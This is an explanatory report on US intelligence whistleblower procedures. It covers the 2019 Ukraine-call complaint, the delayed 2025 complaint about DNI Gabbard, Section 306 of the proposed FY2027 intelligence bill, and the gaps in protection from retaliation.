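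Klitenic relied on privilege and constitutional limits, which Engel's opinion set aside in a footnote. He quoted the statement in which President Clinton, on signing the 1998 act, reserved the president's authority to control the disclosure of certain classified information. He also quoted a 2010 letter in which President Obama's Justice Department said it would be unconstitutional to give intelligence employees "unilateral discretion" to disclose classified information to Congress. Administrations of both parties have therefore claimed some power to withhold complaints, whatever the statute requires.

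Although Coogle criticizes the opinion, she thinks Maguire was probably right at least to consider privilege. The House committee had conceded in 1998 that the complaint procedure could not override a constitutional privilege. The issue became moot on September 25, when the White House published the record of the call and Maguire felt free to send the complaint.

### The later case against Atkinson

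Republicans criticized the evidence from the start. At the hearing on September 26, Devin Nunes, the House committee's senior Republican, objected that the complaint relied on hearsay. Four days later, McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019) asked Atkinson about his office's complaint form. An older version had required first-hand information. A new version without that requirement was dated August 2019, but its file properties gave a creation date of September 24. The three did not know whether the complainant had received the new version.

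On March 24, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee, now chaired by Republican Rick Crawford, voted to release the transcripts of two closed hearings with Atkinson, from September 19 and October 4, 2019 (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The transcripts came out on April 13, after a security review by the DNI's office (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson*, 2026). On the same day Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, released records of Atkinson's review and accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy against Trump (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, 2026).

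Some of the criticism is fair. According to Gabbard, Atkinson's office interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend who was one of the complainant's key sources, and two character references. None of them had first-hand knowledge of the call. Atkinson knew that a transcript existed but never asked for it.

The complainant had also been in touch with the House committee before filing, and did not tick the box on the complaint form that asked about such contact. The Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026) reports that Atkinson confirmed both facts in his October testimony. The complainant told Atkinson's office about the contact only in October, after the press had reported it. The omission counts against the complainant's candor, and it deprived Atkinson of information he might have wanted to consider.

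The charge that he had only second-hand evidence needs qualifying. One witness had read official records of the call, and Atkinson testified that this person corroborated key parts of the complaint. Gabbard's summary quotes a witness who had read the transcript and would not have drawn the complainant's conclusions from it alone. That suggests the record was open to interpretation, but a witness who has read an official record has much better evidence than office gossip.

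The White House's own record then confirmed the central fact, that Trump had told Zelensky to work with Giuliani and Barr to investigate allegations against the Bidens, as Reecer recounts. The parties still disputed whether this was improper pressure, and more interviews in August could hardly have settled that.

Gabbard also faulted Atkinson for never completing an investigation. Atkinson had told the committee that he had not determined whether all the alleged acts took place. But the statute gave him 14 days to decide whether the complaint *appeared* credible, and it did not require first-hand knowledge. Maguire testified in 2019 that Atkinson had done a thorough job in the time available, according to a CNN (2019) transcript.

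Atkinson's statements about whether the complainant was politically biased are hard to reconcile. When he sent the complaint to Maguire in August 2019, he reported "some indicia of an arguable political bias," a remark the Justice Department published that September. The complainant was a registered Democrat who had worked with Biden. Atkinson later testified, however, that he had never considered the complainant politically biased.

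The correspondence also does not fit the accusation by Gabbard's office that Atkinson ignored the Justice Department's advice and sent the complaint to Congress. Atkinson's letter of September 9 contains none of the complaint's allegations, and both Maguire and Engel said that Maguire had supported sending the letter. Maguire himself later gave the complaint to the committees.

Gabbard's office also pointed out that the Justice Department found no campaign finance violation. That finding is relevant to whether Trump committed that crime, but neither it nor the interview records settle whether Congress should have seen the complaint, because Engel's argument did not depend on the strength of the evidence.

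### The same facts under the amended law

Who has the final say on whether a complaint is urgent remained unsettled for more than two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) lists this among the problems that Congress then tried to fix. The two 2022 laws affect different parts of the argument for withholding the complaint.

| Ground for withholding in 2019 | Position since the 2022 amendments |
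|---|---|
| The DNI may decide for himself whether a complaint is urgent | The fiscal 2022 law removed this ground by giving inspectors general the sole say within the executive branch |
| The activity must fall under the DNI's authority | The fiscal 2023 law removed this condition |
| The problem must relate to an intelligence activity | Remains |
| A president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity | Remains open to argument |
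| The president may claim privilege | Remains |

The first change would have mattered most. With it in force, Atkinson's finding would have settled the question of urgency for Maguire and Engel, even if Engel had the better reading of "intelligence activity." The second change alone would not have been enough. Engel could have dropped his references to the DNI's authority and still argued that the call was diplomacy. (The wider definition came from the Senate. The House's bill had nothing comparable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act*.)

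However, the result now depends heavily on who the ICIG is. Of the three officials who took a position on urgency in 2019, only Atkinson thought the complaint qualified. An ICIG who shared Engel's view could stop the same complaint today.

The claim about the restricted computer system would be stronger now. Maguire had no authority over how the White House stored its transcripts, which seriously weakened the claim under the old definition but no longer matters. A complainant could also argue that running a computer system for secret intelligence programs is itself an intelligence activity.

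A DNI who wanted to withhold the complaint today could still say, as Maguire's office did, that the president might claim privilege or that the Constitution lets the president control the information.

### What brought the complaint out

In his October letter, Engel wrote that Atkinson's notice to the committees "led directly" to the release. The notice was important, but the complainant had already been in touch with the House committee and could lawfully have told the committees that the complaint existed. In the notice, Atkinson added an official finding that the complaint was credible and urgent, and told Congress that the DNI was withholding it. He may not have needed Maguire's support to send the notice, because the statute directs the ICIG to report unresolved disputes with the DNI to the committees.

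The DNI's office declined to comply with the subpoena for the complaint, but the subpoena helped bring Maguire before the committee in public. Maguire thanked Schiff for postponing the hearing by a week so that the executive branch could finish its consultations. The administration took the hearing date more seriously than the statutory deadline, and the complaint arrived the night before Maguire testified.

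Press coverage probably did more to get the complaint released. Until September 18, Schiff was demanding a document whose subject no official would tell him. A week after the first report on the president's communications, the White House published the record of the call, which removed Maguire's stated reason for waiting. The impeachment announcement came in the same week, so the timing does not prove that the coverage caused the release. But the Post's sources included former officials and unnamed people familiar with the matter, so the lawful route may have succeeded only because some people bypassed it by talking to the press.

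A House majority from the other party was the hardest factor to replace. Both committees had Atkinson's notice. The Senate committee, under a Republican chairman, questioned Maguire behind closed doors, while Schiff held his hearing in public and the House majority opened an impeachment inquiry. Nunes said that the committee should have pursued the matter with a "quiet, sober inquiry," as it did with other whistleblowers. He also said that both parties had wanted to protect the complaint process until about a week before the hearing, so a Republican chairman might well have asked for the complaint too, and might have received it in private. But he would have had less power to impose consequences for withholding it, since he would have been unlikely to threaten a president of his own party with impeachment.

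## The 2025 complaint that took months to reach Congress

Since 2022, the DNI has had no say in whether a complaint is an urgent concern, but a complaint still stalled at a later step in 2025. An intelligence employee had complained to the ICIG about the handling of a secret intelligence report, and the complaint concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. On June 6, 2025, the employee asked for the security direction needed to contact the intelligence committees directly. The Gang of Eight read a redacted copy of the complaint in early February 2026, but three weeks later the employee still had not received the direction.

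### From April 2025 to February 2026

Most of the dates come from two letters. Christopher Fox, the current ICIG, wrote to the committees on February 2, 2026. The complainant's lawyers gave their own chronology on February 11, in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), and quoted Fox at length. The lawyers represent one side of the dispute, but they and Fox agree on nearly all the dates.

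In mid-April 2025 the complainant sent the ICIG's office a one-page account. The complainant left out compartmented information (secrets limited to a named list of people) because they did not know who in the office would read the account. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence, which the complainant finished submitting on May 21. The ICIG treats that date as the filing date.

Fox summarized two allegations. One was that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The other was that the responsible agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. Journalists interpreted the first allegation as being against Gabbard. The whistleblower's lawyers wrote that their client understood the complaint differently from the way Fox described it, but they did not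 explain how.

On June 4, Tamara Johnson, then the acting ICIG, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On June 9, after getting new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. Nobody told the complainant about the June 9 finding. The lawyers learned of it from Fox's letter almost eight months later and still did not know what the new evidence was.

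The complainant had asked for security direction on the day the ICIG's office sent word of the first finding, before the second was made. Johnson's counsel passed the request to the DNI's acting general counsel that same day and asked about it at least once a month after that. The June 9 finding did not cancel the request, and Fox confirmed that the finding had "no legal effect" on the complainant's right to go to the committees directly.

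Fox took office on October 16 and heard about the case from his staff the next day. On November 21 the lawyers renewed the request in a letter to Gabbard, sent through the ICIG and copied to both committees. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard on December 4. She approved delivery of the complaint on January 30, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. The Wall Street Journal revealed on February 2 that the complaint existed, and the Gang of Eight got access to it the next day, as Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*.

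Some accounts put the delay at eight months and others at nine. The difference comes mostly from the starting point.

| Counting from | Time to February 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| First contact with the ICIG, mid-April 2025 | about 290 days, or nine and a half months |
| Completed complaint, May 21 | 258 days, or eight months and 13 days |
| Request for security direction, June 6 | 242 days, or three days short of eight months |

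Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, wrote that the complainant had filed "over nine months earlier in May 2025". That is wrong if the complaint was filed on May 21. Nine months is correct only when counted from the April contact. The best figure for judging the DNI's office is 242 days, counted from June 6, because nobody had asked the office for anything before then. The 2019 complaint reached both committees 44 days after the employee filed it.

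### Why it took 242 days

Warner accused Gabbard of missing a 21-day limit, which combines the ICIG's 14 days and the DNI's seven. She replied in the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* that the limit applies only to a complaint that is both urgent and credible. She was right on this point. Johnson never found the complaint credible, so the DNI's seven days never began.

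Jack Dever, Gabbard's general counsel, added that the law sets no deadline for security direction. The complainant's lawyers conceded he might be "technically correct" but argued that no reasonable person would think the DNI could take as long as she liked.

If Johnson had found the complaint credible on June 4, Gabbard would have had to forward it by June 11. Perversely, because Johnson could not tell whether it was credible, it went through a process with no deadline. The same will often happen to complaints that are hard to check in two weeks, and the engineer's claim about 200 AI trials could easily be one of them.

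Gabbard also said she had not known that she had to provide security direction. According to Fox, she told him at the December 4 meeting that her former acting general counsel had never informed her of this requirement and that she had received no request from the ICIG's office. This is consistent with Fox's account of the monthly inquiries, which went to the acting general counsel.

It is harder to reconcile with Warner's remark to the Associated Press that the Gang of Eight had spent six months negotiating with the DNI over the complaint, which would mean the talks began in about August. Perhaps he meant that they had negotiated with her staff. The lawyers' letter of November 21 was addressed to her personally, although she may not have seen it before the meeting.

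Even if Gabbard knew nothing until December 4, that explains only 181 of the 242 days. She promised Fox the direction "as soon as practicable" and then took another 57 days to approve the delivery. She said she first saw the complaint about two weeks before February 7, roughly seven weeks after the promise.

Gabbard also cited the secrecy of the material. She said the complainant had chosen to put highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint itself, when a reference to it would have allowed a lower classification. The ICIG therefore had to keep everything in a safe. The complainant's lawyers answered that their client's one-page narrative contained no compartmented information, and that the secret evidence came later, at the investigators' request and by a method the investigators chose. Gabbard may have been describing the full file from May, while the lawyers were describing the page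 from April.

Fox did support Gabbard on how sensitive the file was. He called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, and wrote that its originating agency would normally allow only oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had been sensitive enough to require hand delivery to Congress.

But that earlier case also shows that the office knew what to do. Within four days of Gabbard's approval, Fox delivered the 2025 complaint by hand, and the members read it, took no notes and gave it back. The file's secrecy was a good reason to be careful about who saw it and where, and it may have justified a few weeks of legal review, but it does not explain why the complainant heard nothing for months.

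Fox's reasons for the delay included the government shutdown and the handover from Johnson. Both came in October, when the request was already about four months old.

The lawyers concluded that Gabbard was deliberately obstructing their client, and Warner called the delay an effort to "bury" the complaint. Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, at first denied any delay, according to Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. The known facts are consistent with deliberate obstruction, but also with an acting lawyer letting an awkward request sit in an office that faced no penalty for ignoring it. Determining which explanation is right would require the office's internal messages.

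### Whether the complaint had merit

The Republican chairmen of both committees rejected the complaint within days of seeing it. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate committee, called it another attempt by the president's critics to undermine policies they disliked (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). Rick Crawford, who chairs the House committee, told CBS News that Johnson and Fox had both found the complaint not credible and that the coverage was a smear. After reading the complaint, Himes said he was still concerned about its contents and the delay.

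Crawford overstated the findings. Johnson found one of the two allegations not credible and could not assess the other, and Fox made no further finding. Gabbard accurately said that neither inspector general had found the complaint credible.

Fox's criticism of the first allegation is reasonable, but almost any complaint about motive has the same weakness. He wrote that the complainant could not have known why someone limited the report's distribution and was only speculating, and that there are many legitimate reasons to restrict very sensitive intelligence. An employee who sees a report disappear from the usual channels rarely sees the discussion that led to it. The ICIG's office has since turned down the abuse-of-authority complaint described earlier on similar grounds. If complainants need direct evidence of what their superiors were thinking, few complaints of this kind will be accepted.

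Fox also disagreed with Johnson's finding that the complaint was urgent, but he let it stand because he felt bound to respect a lawful decision by his predecessor. If the same complaint had arrived after October 16, it would probably have failed at this first step, and his office's flow chart shows no route to the committees for complaints that fail there. The inspector general's sole authority to decide urgency protected this complainant from Gabbard, but only because Johnson still held the job in June.

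### Gabbard's adviser in the inspector general's office

On May 9, 2025, between the complainant's first contact and the completed complaint, Gabbard placed Dennis Kirk, one of her top advisers, in the ICIG's office. According to a Washington Post article that Whistleblower Aid quotes, Kirk reported to Gabbard, not Johnson. Representative Stephen Lynch wrote to Johnson that the appointment raised "troubling questions" about her office's independence. Coleman replied that Kirk was there as part of the transition team and had found evidence of "overwhelming and intentional politicization" by the inspector general's staff.

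Greenblatt (2026), in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, called it deeply problematic to put people with evident political loyalties in such an office. Greenblatt was the Interior Department's inspector general and chaired the council of federal inspectors general. He vouched for Johnson's integrity but was uneasy about Fox, who had been a senior adviser to Gabbard a few months before his appointment. He said he did not know the specific facts of the case.

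Neither Greenblatt nor the lawyers allege that Kirk read the complaint or influenced its handling. Johnson made both of her findings after Kirk arrived, and the first helped the complainant. Fox had a low opinion of the complaint, but he pressed Gabbard for the direction and told Congress that the complainant still had a right to proceed. That is some evidence of his independence, although he didn't raise the matter with her in person until 48 days after his first briefing.

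The placement may have done more harm by discouraging other people from complaining. This complainant was already worried in April about who inside the office would see the details. An employee with a grievance against the DNI would have had a much better reason to worry after reading that the DNI's adviser worked there.

### What the Gang of Eight could not see

Complaints sent by the direct path go to the full committees, but in February only eight leaders saw this one. They included just two of the Senate committee's 17 members, Cotton and Warner. Ron Wyden, who has served on the committee for more than 25 years and has long worked on whistleblower law, was not among them.

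Dever argued that the hand delivery satisfied the DNI's duty to notify Congress. He also told the lawyers that their client could tell Congress the complaint existed but not describe its contents. The lawyers replied that he had confused two separate rights, since the statute also lets the employee submit the complaint itself once the DNI has given direction. The lawyers' argument is stronger, because the statutory paragraph makes no exception for material that an agency would normally share only with the Gang of Eight. A DNI might reply that "appropriate security practices" include limiting the audience, but she would have to put that in a direction, and Gabbard had not issued one.

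The eight members did not see the whole complaint either. Warner said their copy was heavily redacted. Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, argued that nobody could fairly have reached Cotton's conclusion from it. The redactions also made it hard for Democrats to show that the allegations were true.

Members of the Gang of Eight then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. The DNI's office replied that the intelligence agencies could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", according to a February 24 letter in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for an intelligence report. They asked whether the president himself had asserted the privilege, when and on what basis, and, if not, who had.

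The 2019 complaint described the president's own phone call, which gave the White House at least an obvious starting point for its privilege claim. The report in the 2025 case seems different, because press accounts described an intercepted call between two foreigners discussing someone close to Trump in connection with Iran. Some accounts named his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, but Warner and Himes said they could not confirm this without the report. They argued that executive privilege protects the deliberations of the president and his senior advisers, and that Kushner was not a senior official. They also pointed out that agencies routinely mask Americans' names in such reports, so a name alone would be no reason to withhold one.

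Their argument looks strong, but nobody outside the executive branch can fully test it. A report could repeat something the president told an adviser in confidence. In the reply that Warner and Himes quoted, the DNI's office did not claim that this report did.

The committees could hardly check the complaint without the report. The complaint's first allegation was about who had been allowed to read the report and why, and the second was about a possible crime that the agency's lawyers knew of. A member who has seen neither the report nor the full complaint can only decide whether to trust the complainant or the agency, and in February the members split along party lines.

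The complainant followed the procedure throughout. On February 3 the lawyers warned that they would offer the committees their own unclassified briefing if they received no direction by February 6. In Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), they asked the committees for help getting an answer from the DNI. On February 11 they gave Gabbard two more days and threatened to go to federal court, where they would have had to overcome the statute's bar on judicial review.

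According to Warner and Himes, the complainant still had no direction on February 24, 263 days after asking for it. It is unclear whether the complainant later met the committees or sued, or whether Congress ever received the report. Gabbard has since left, and an acting DNI was in charge by June 22 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*). The duty to give the direction passed to whoever held the post.

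### Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill

The 2022 amendments addressed the 2019 dispute but set no deadline for security direction. They also left the DNI responsible for giving that direction, even when the complaint is about the DNI.

Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would add the missing deadline. An employee who gave notice and received no direction from the DNI within seven calendar days could go to the committees without it. In this case, the complainant could have done so after June 13, 2025, almost eight months before the Gang of Eight saw anything.

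In its report on the bill, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes the section as requiring inspectors general to provide the guidance within seven days, but the bill puts no such duty on them. The bill's wording is probably better for complainants, because an inspector general who had to provide the DNI's direction could be stuck waiting for it, as Johnson and Fox were, while under the bill an official who doesn't respond loses control over the timing.

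Even under section 306, a DNI whose lawyers delayed the employee's notice might argue that the seven days had not begun, because the notice goes through the inspector general. A DNI could also answer on the sixth day with conditions that were hard to meet. And section 306 amends only the statutes for the ICIG and the CIA, so a National Security Agency employee could rely on the deadline when complaining to the ICIG but not when complaining to the Pentagon's inspector general.

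The section would not give the committees the underlying report, settle a claim of privilege, or help an employee whose complaint the inspector general considered not urgent. Wyden welcomed the section as a fix he had long sought, but pointed out that some whistleblowers do not want their agency heads to receive the details of their complaints, for fear of retaliation. He offered an amendment with further whistleblower protections, some of which the committee had included in its bills for up to five years in a row. The amendment failed 8 to 9, with every Republican voting against it.

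The deadline had support from both parties. Cotton, who had defended Gabbard's handling of the complaint in February, reported the bill to the Senate on May 20, after the committee approved it by 14 votes to 3. As of early September, LegiScan's *US SB4615* (2026) listed the committee's written report of August 5 as the latest step. In November, the U.S. Code still had no deadline for security direction.

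The House committee approved a rival bill on July 20. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) listed new law enforcement powers for the ICIG among the bill's main measures, but no deadline for security direction. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that Fox supports those powers and told lawmakers they would help his office find misconduct sooner and preserve evidence. The powers might have helped Johnson assess the allegation about the unreported crime, but would not have made Gabbard answer the complainant.

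Section 306 could still pass as part of a larger bill. In December 2025 the House passed the previous year's intelligence bill as an attachment to the annual defense bill, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). The new defense bill passed the House by only 216 to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and a Senate vote to take up its own version failed that month, according to Legis1. If Congress does not enact section 306 before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats, including Himes, who has read the redacted complaint, are preparing investigations into the administration's handling of the spy agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump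 handling, Democrats say*.

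## Protection from retaliation and its limits

Employees can still lose a promotion, a job or a security clearance for filing a complaint, even if they follow every step of the procedure. Congress created the procedure in 1998, but intelligence staff had no detailed rules against punishing people who used it until 2012, and contractors had none until 2018. The rules forbid retaliation in broad terms but leave enforcement mostly to the agencies accused of it.

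### How the protections came about

A 1989 law lets most federal employees take a claim of reprisal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that can reinstate them with back pay (Perry 2014, *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*). If they lose there, they can appeal to a federal court. Congress left the intelligence agencies out of that law.

The 1998 act filled little of this gap because it set up a complaint procedure but did not expressly ban punishing the people who used it. An employee who suffered reprisal could only file a new urgent concern about the reprisal, through the same procedure.

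When Congress created the ICIG in 2010, it banned reprisals for complaints to that office but gave no guidance on how to enforce the ban. President Obama provided some in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which prohibited retaliation through personnel decisions or security clearances, required agencies to review claims of retaliation, and created an appeal to a panel of inspectors general. In July 2014 Congress put much of this into two statutes. 50 U.S.C. 3234 covers personnel actions such as firing, demotion and reassignment, and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) covers clearances and access to secrets.

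Neither the directive nor the 2014 law protected contractors' jobs. A separate 2014 directive for the intelligence agencies did protect contractors' clearances, as DeVine notes, and in January 2018 Congress protected both their jobs and their clearances by statute. The engineer in the hypothetical case works for a contractor, so she depends on the 2018 law.

### What counts as a protected disclosure

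A protected disclosure is a report made to a recipient and in a way that the law shields from retaliation. The person making it must reasonably believe that it shows one of the following:

- a violation of a federal law, rule or regulation
- mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

This standard is easier to meet than the one for an urgent concern. Nobody has to find the report credible first, and mismanagement does not have to be "serious or flagrant". A complaint that the ICIG rejects as not urgent can still be a protected disclosure.

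The list of recipients is stricter and depends on the kind of retaliation. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a review of how the Justice Department treats FBI whistleblowers, gives the lists for both statutes.

| Recipient | Protection from firing or demotion | Protection from losing a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the employee's chain of command | Yes | Yes |
| Agency official responsible for the subject, up to the agency head | Yes | Yes |
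| The agency's own inspector general | Yes | Yes |
| DNI | Yes | Yes |
| ICIG | Yes | In certain circumstances |
| Intelligence committees and their members | Yes | In certain circumstances |
| Press | No | No |

The "certain circumstances" are mainly those in which the employee follows the urgent-concern procedure. An engineer who called a member of the Senate intelligence committee without following it would have firm protection against being fired for the call, but weaker protection against losing her clearance. She can't do her job without a clearance, so the right-hand column is the safer guide.

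Many retaliation claims at the FBI, which has its own statute for personnel actions, used to fail because the employee had told the wrong person. Until December 2016, an FBI employee who told an immediate supervisor about wrongdoing usually had no protection. Justice Department investigators closed 38 retaliation complaints between 2009 and 2013, 19 of them partly because the employee had told someone who was not on the list of approved recipients. After Congress added supervisors to the list, the share of complaints closed partly for this reason fell to an estimated 4 percent.

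Ordinary federal employees have more freedom. The law protects their disclosures to anyone, including a newspaper, as long as the information is not classified and no law specifically forbids its release.

### How a retaliation claim proceeds

Suppose the engineer reports the false test figures to the agency's inspector general, and six weeks later she loses her place on the project. She would start by reporting the reprisal to the same inspector general. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* advises people in her position to document what happened and describes inspectors general as responsible for "enforcing" the protections. That word overstates their power, because they can only investigate and recommend.

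The inspector general decides whether she was removed because of her report. If so, the inspector general can recommend a correction, such as giving her the position back. PPD-19 requires the agency head to "carefully consider" the recommendation but not to accept it. Even when an agency accepts a finding, it may not act on it. In testimony to Congress, the Pentagon inspector general's office (DoD OIG) raised the need for managers to act promptly on reprisal cases that the office had substantiated.

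If she loses, she can ask the ICIG to convene a three-member external review panel, which the ICIG chairs. The ICIG may refuse. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, the test is whether the original decision contained a "clear error" that might have changed the result, so a panel would not simply rehear her case. A panel has 180 days to complete its review. If it sides with her, it too can only make a recommendation, which the agency head must consider but may reject. The ICIG reports the agency heads' responses, including refusals, to the intelligence committees every year.

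A complainant must exhaust the agency's process before asking for a panel, so an inspector general can block the appeal by never reaching a decision. The Daily Beast reported in February 2018 that this happened to a CIA officer known in court as James Pars. He had complained that his superior at a base in a war zone took staff on unnecessary errands through areas under rocket fire. He was then sent home early with a poor performance review, and he filed a reprisal complaint in April 2015. The directive endorsed a limit of 240 days for such cases. After about 630 days he still had no ruling to appeal, so he sued. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because PPD-19 states that it creates no right to sue.

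The first case to reach a panel showed that the process can work. A whistleblower alleged that George Ellard, the National Security Agency's inspector general, had retaliated against him for reporting wasteful spending on a conference. The Pentagon's inspector general had rejected the claim. The panel reversed that decision, and the NSA's director, Mike Rogers, fired Ellard, according to The Daily Beast. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, said the case made other inspectors general less supportive of the directive, because they had expected the first person punished under it to be a manager.

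The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that the protections are "toothless" without an independent body to enforce them. The usual counterargument, that an agency head must be free to keep secrets from someone who seems untrustworthy, is reasonable for clearances but hardly explains why an agency head should be able to refuse back pay or a promotion. Congress does not seem to think that secrecy rules out an independent remedy, since in December 2022 it gave FBI staff, who all hold clearances, the right to go to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

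The law lets FBI staff take a retaliation allegation to the Merit Systems Protection Board if they have no decision 180 days after the FBI receives it. But other Justice Department offices receive these allegations, not the FBI, and GAO found in 2024 that no one in the department could determine when the 180 days began.

### The agency's defense and the loss of a clearance

An agency can defeat a claim by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway. Without some such defense, an employee who expected to be fired for theft could block the firing by filing a complaint first. How easily an agency can use the defense depends on the standard of proof. In March 2024 DeVine gave the standard as a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. In FBI personnel cases, the bureau has to meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence.

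The defense is especially useful in clearance cases, because people who handle secrets every day sometimes break the rules for handling them. If investigators examined the engineer's record after her complaint, they might find that she had once saved a log on the wrong system. The breach could be real, but the agency might have overlooked it if committed by someone who hadn't complained.

Revoking a clearance is probably the most effective penalty an agency has, because without one the engineer could not do secret work for any agency or contractor, whereas dismissal ends only one job. The courts offer little help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, so even ordinary federal employees usually cannot contest a denial there. The 2014 clearance statute provides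 neither judicial review nor a right to sue.

It does let employees appeal within the executive branch and keep their jobs during the appeal "to the extent practicable". If the agency finds retaliation, it "shall take specific corrective action" to return the employee, as nearly as practicable and reasonable, to the position they would have been in without it. On paper, this duty is stronger than the one in PPD-19, which is to consider a recommendation.

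The Justice Department took a decade to bring its rules close to that law. Its 2018 policy gave FBI staff 30 days to appeal instead of the statute's 90, and the FBI told GAO's auditors that it had followed the policy. The department corrected the deadline in July 2024, but the new policy still did not require corrective action after a finding of retaliation. Under that policy, an employee whose clearance the FBI suspends can claim retaliation only after the suspension has lasted more than a year.

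### Who must keep a complainant's name secret

An employer cannot retaliate against a complainant it cannot identify, so keeping the name secret may protect the employee better than any later remedy. An inspector general may not reveal an employee's name without consent, except when disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community may also give the name to a Justice Department official who is deciding whether to prosecute.

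The statutes that require a whistleblower's identity to be kept confidential bind inspectors general and few others. DeVine found in 2024 that they do not bar journalists or members of Congress from revealing a complainant's name if they learn it. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies may release from their records, but it has exceptions, including one for disclosures to Congress. A separate law protects the identities of undercover officers. POGO wants Congress to treat the deliberate exposure of a whistleblower as retaliation and to let the victim sue.

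Whistleblowers' names can also spread inside the offices meant to protect them. GAO found that between 2016 and 2018 many restricted whistleblower records were open to staff of the Pentagon's inspector general who had no need to know, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdogs Allowed Some Improper Access to Whistleblower Files* (2019).

In a small secret program, confidentiality may fail even if everyone obeys the rules. If only three people have seen both the engineer's logs and her company's report, an investigator's first question about the discrepancy will narrow the possible sources to those three.

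### How often claims succeed

There seems to be no published success rate for the intelligence community as a whole. Several sets of figures cover parts of it.

| Cases | Number | Result for complainants |
|---|---|---|
| Reprisal claims investigated at six intelligence agencies, 2010–2016 | 61 | 1 upheld |
| Reprisal investigations that the ICIG completed, October 2025 – March 2026 | 6 | 1 partly upheld |
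| FBI claims that Justice Department adjudicators closed, 2018–2022 | 50 | 4 orders for corrective action, 8 settlements |
| FBI claims of retaliation through clearances, closed 2018–2023 | 4 | None upheld |

The first row is the source of an often-repeated claim that only one in 190 intelligence whistleblowers won. The Daily Beast obtained the figures from memos about an inspection that the ICIG's office abandoned in April 2017. The six agencies had received 190 allegations of reprisal. Their inspectors general investigated 61 of them, rejecting 57 and upholding one, which leaves three unaccounted for. They upheld one in 190 of the allegations received, but one in 61 of those they investigated.

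The difference matters because some of the other 129 may not have been whistleblower cases. The CIA sent 21 of its 62 to other offices, mostly the equal employment opportunity office. But the agencies also differed in how much they investigated. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency together investigated 44 of 168 allegations, about a quarter, while the other three agencies investigated 17 of 22.

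The period also began more than two years before PPD-19, so the figures are an imperfect test of the directive. Later coverage has exaggerated the claim. NTD reported that complainants waited an average of 742 days, but that was the length of the one successful case.

The source calls for caution because Pars, the CIA officer, was one of the six inspectors and had not told his superiors that he was suing over the same issue. The ICIG's acting head removed him and then stopped the inspection. Rob Johnson, a former deputy in the office, agreed that Pars had a conflict of interest but said one inspector could hardly have distorted a report built on verifiable numbers. He also recalled cases in which investigators had not spoken to witnesses they should have. There was also pressure toward a favorable finding, which the office's general counsel said would help PPD-19 survive a change of president,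 according to a memo of the first planning meeting. The counts are more trustworthy than the memos' harsh conclusions, at least one of which Pars reportedly wrote.

GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) is the most thorough outside review, but it examined the process and did not assess whether cases were decided correctly. GAO studied the ICIG and the inspectors general of five of the largest intelligence agencies, interviewed 39 investigators and read a selection of case files. The six offices received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in fiscal 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of these, taking between 113 and 410 days on average, depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

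Three of the six offices did not consistently record that they had notified people who claimed reprisal, as their own policies required. Without a notice, a complainant may not know that a case has ended or that an appeal is possible. GAO made 23 recommendations, and the offices accepted them. In July 2022 the ICIG, who chairs the appeal panels, was still working on a revised investigations manual. By that November the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's inspector general had carried out all three recommendations made to it.

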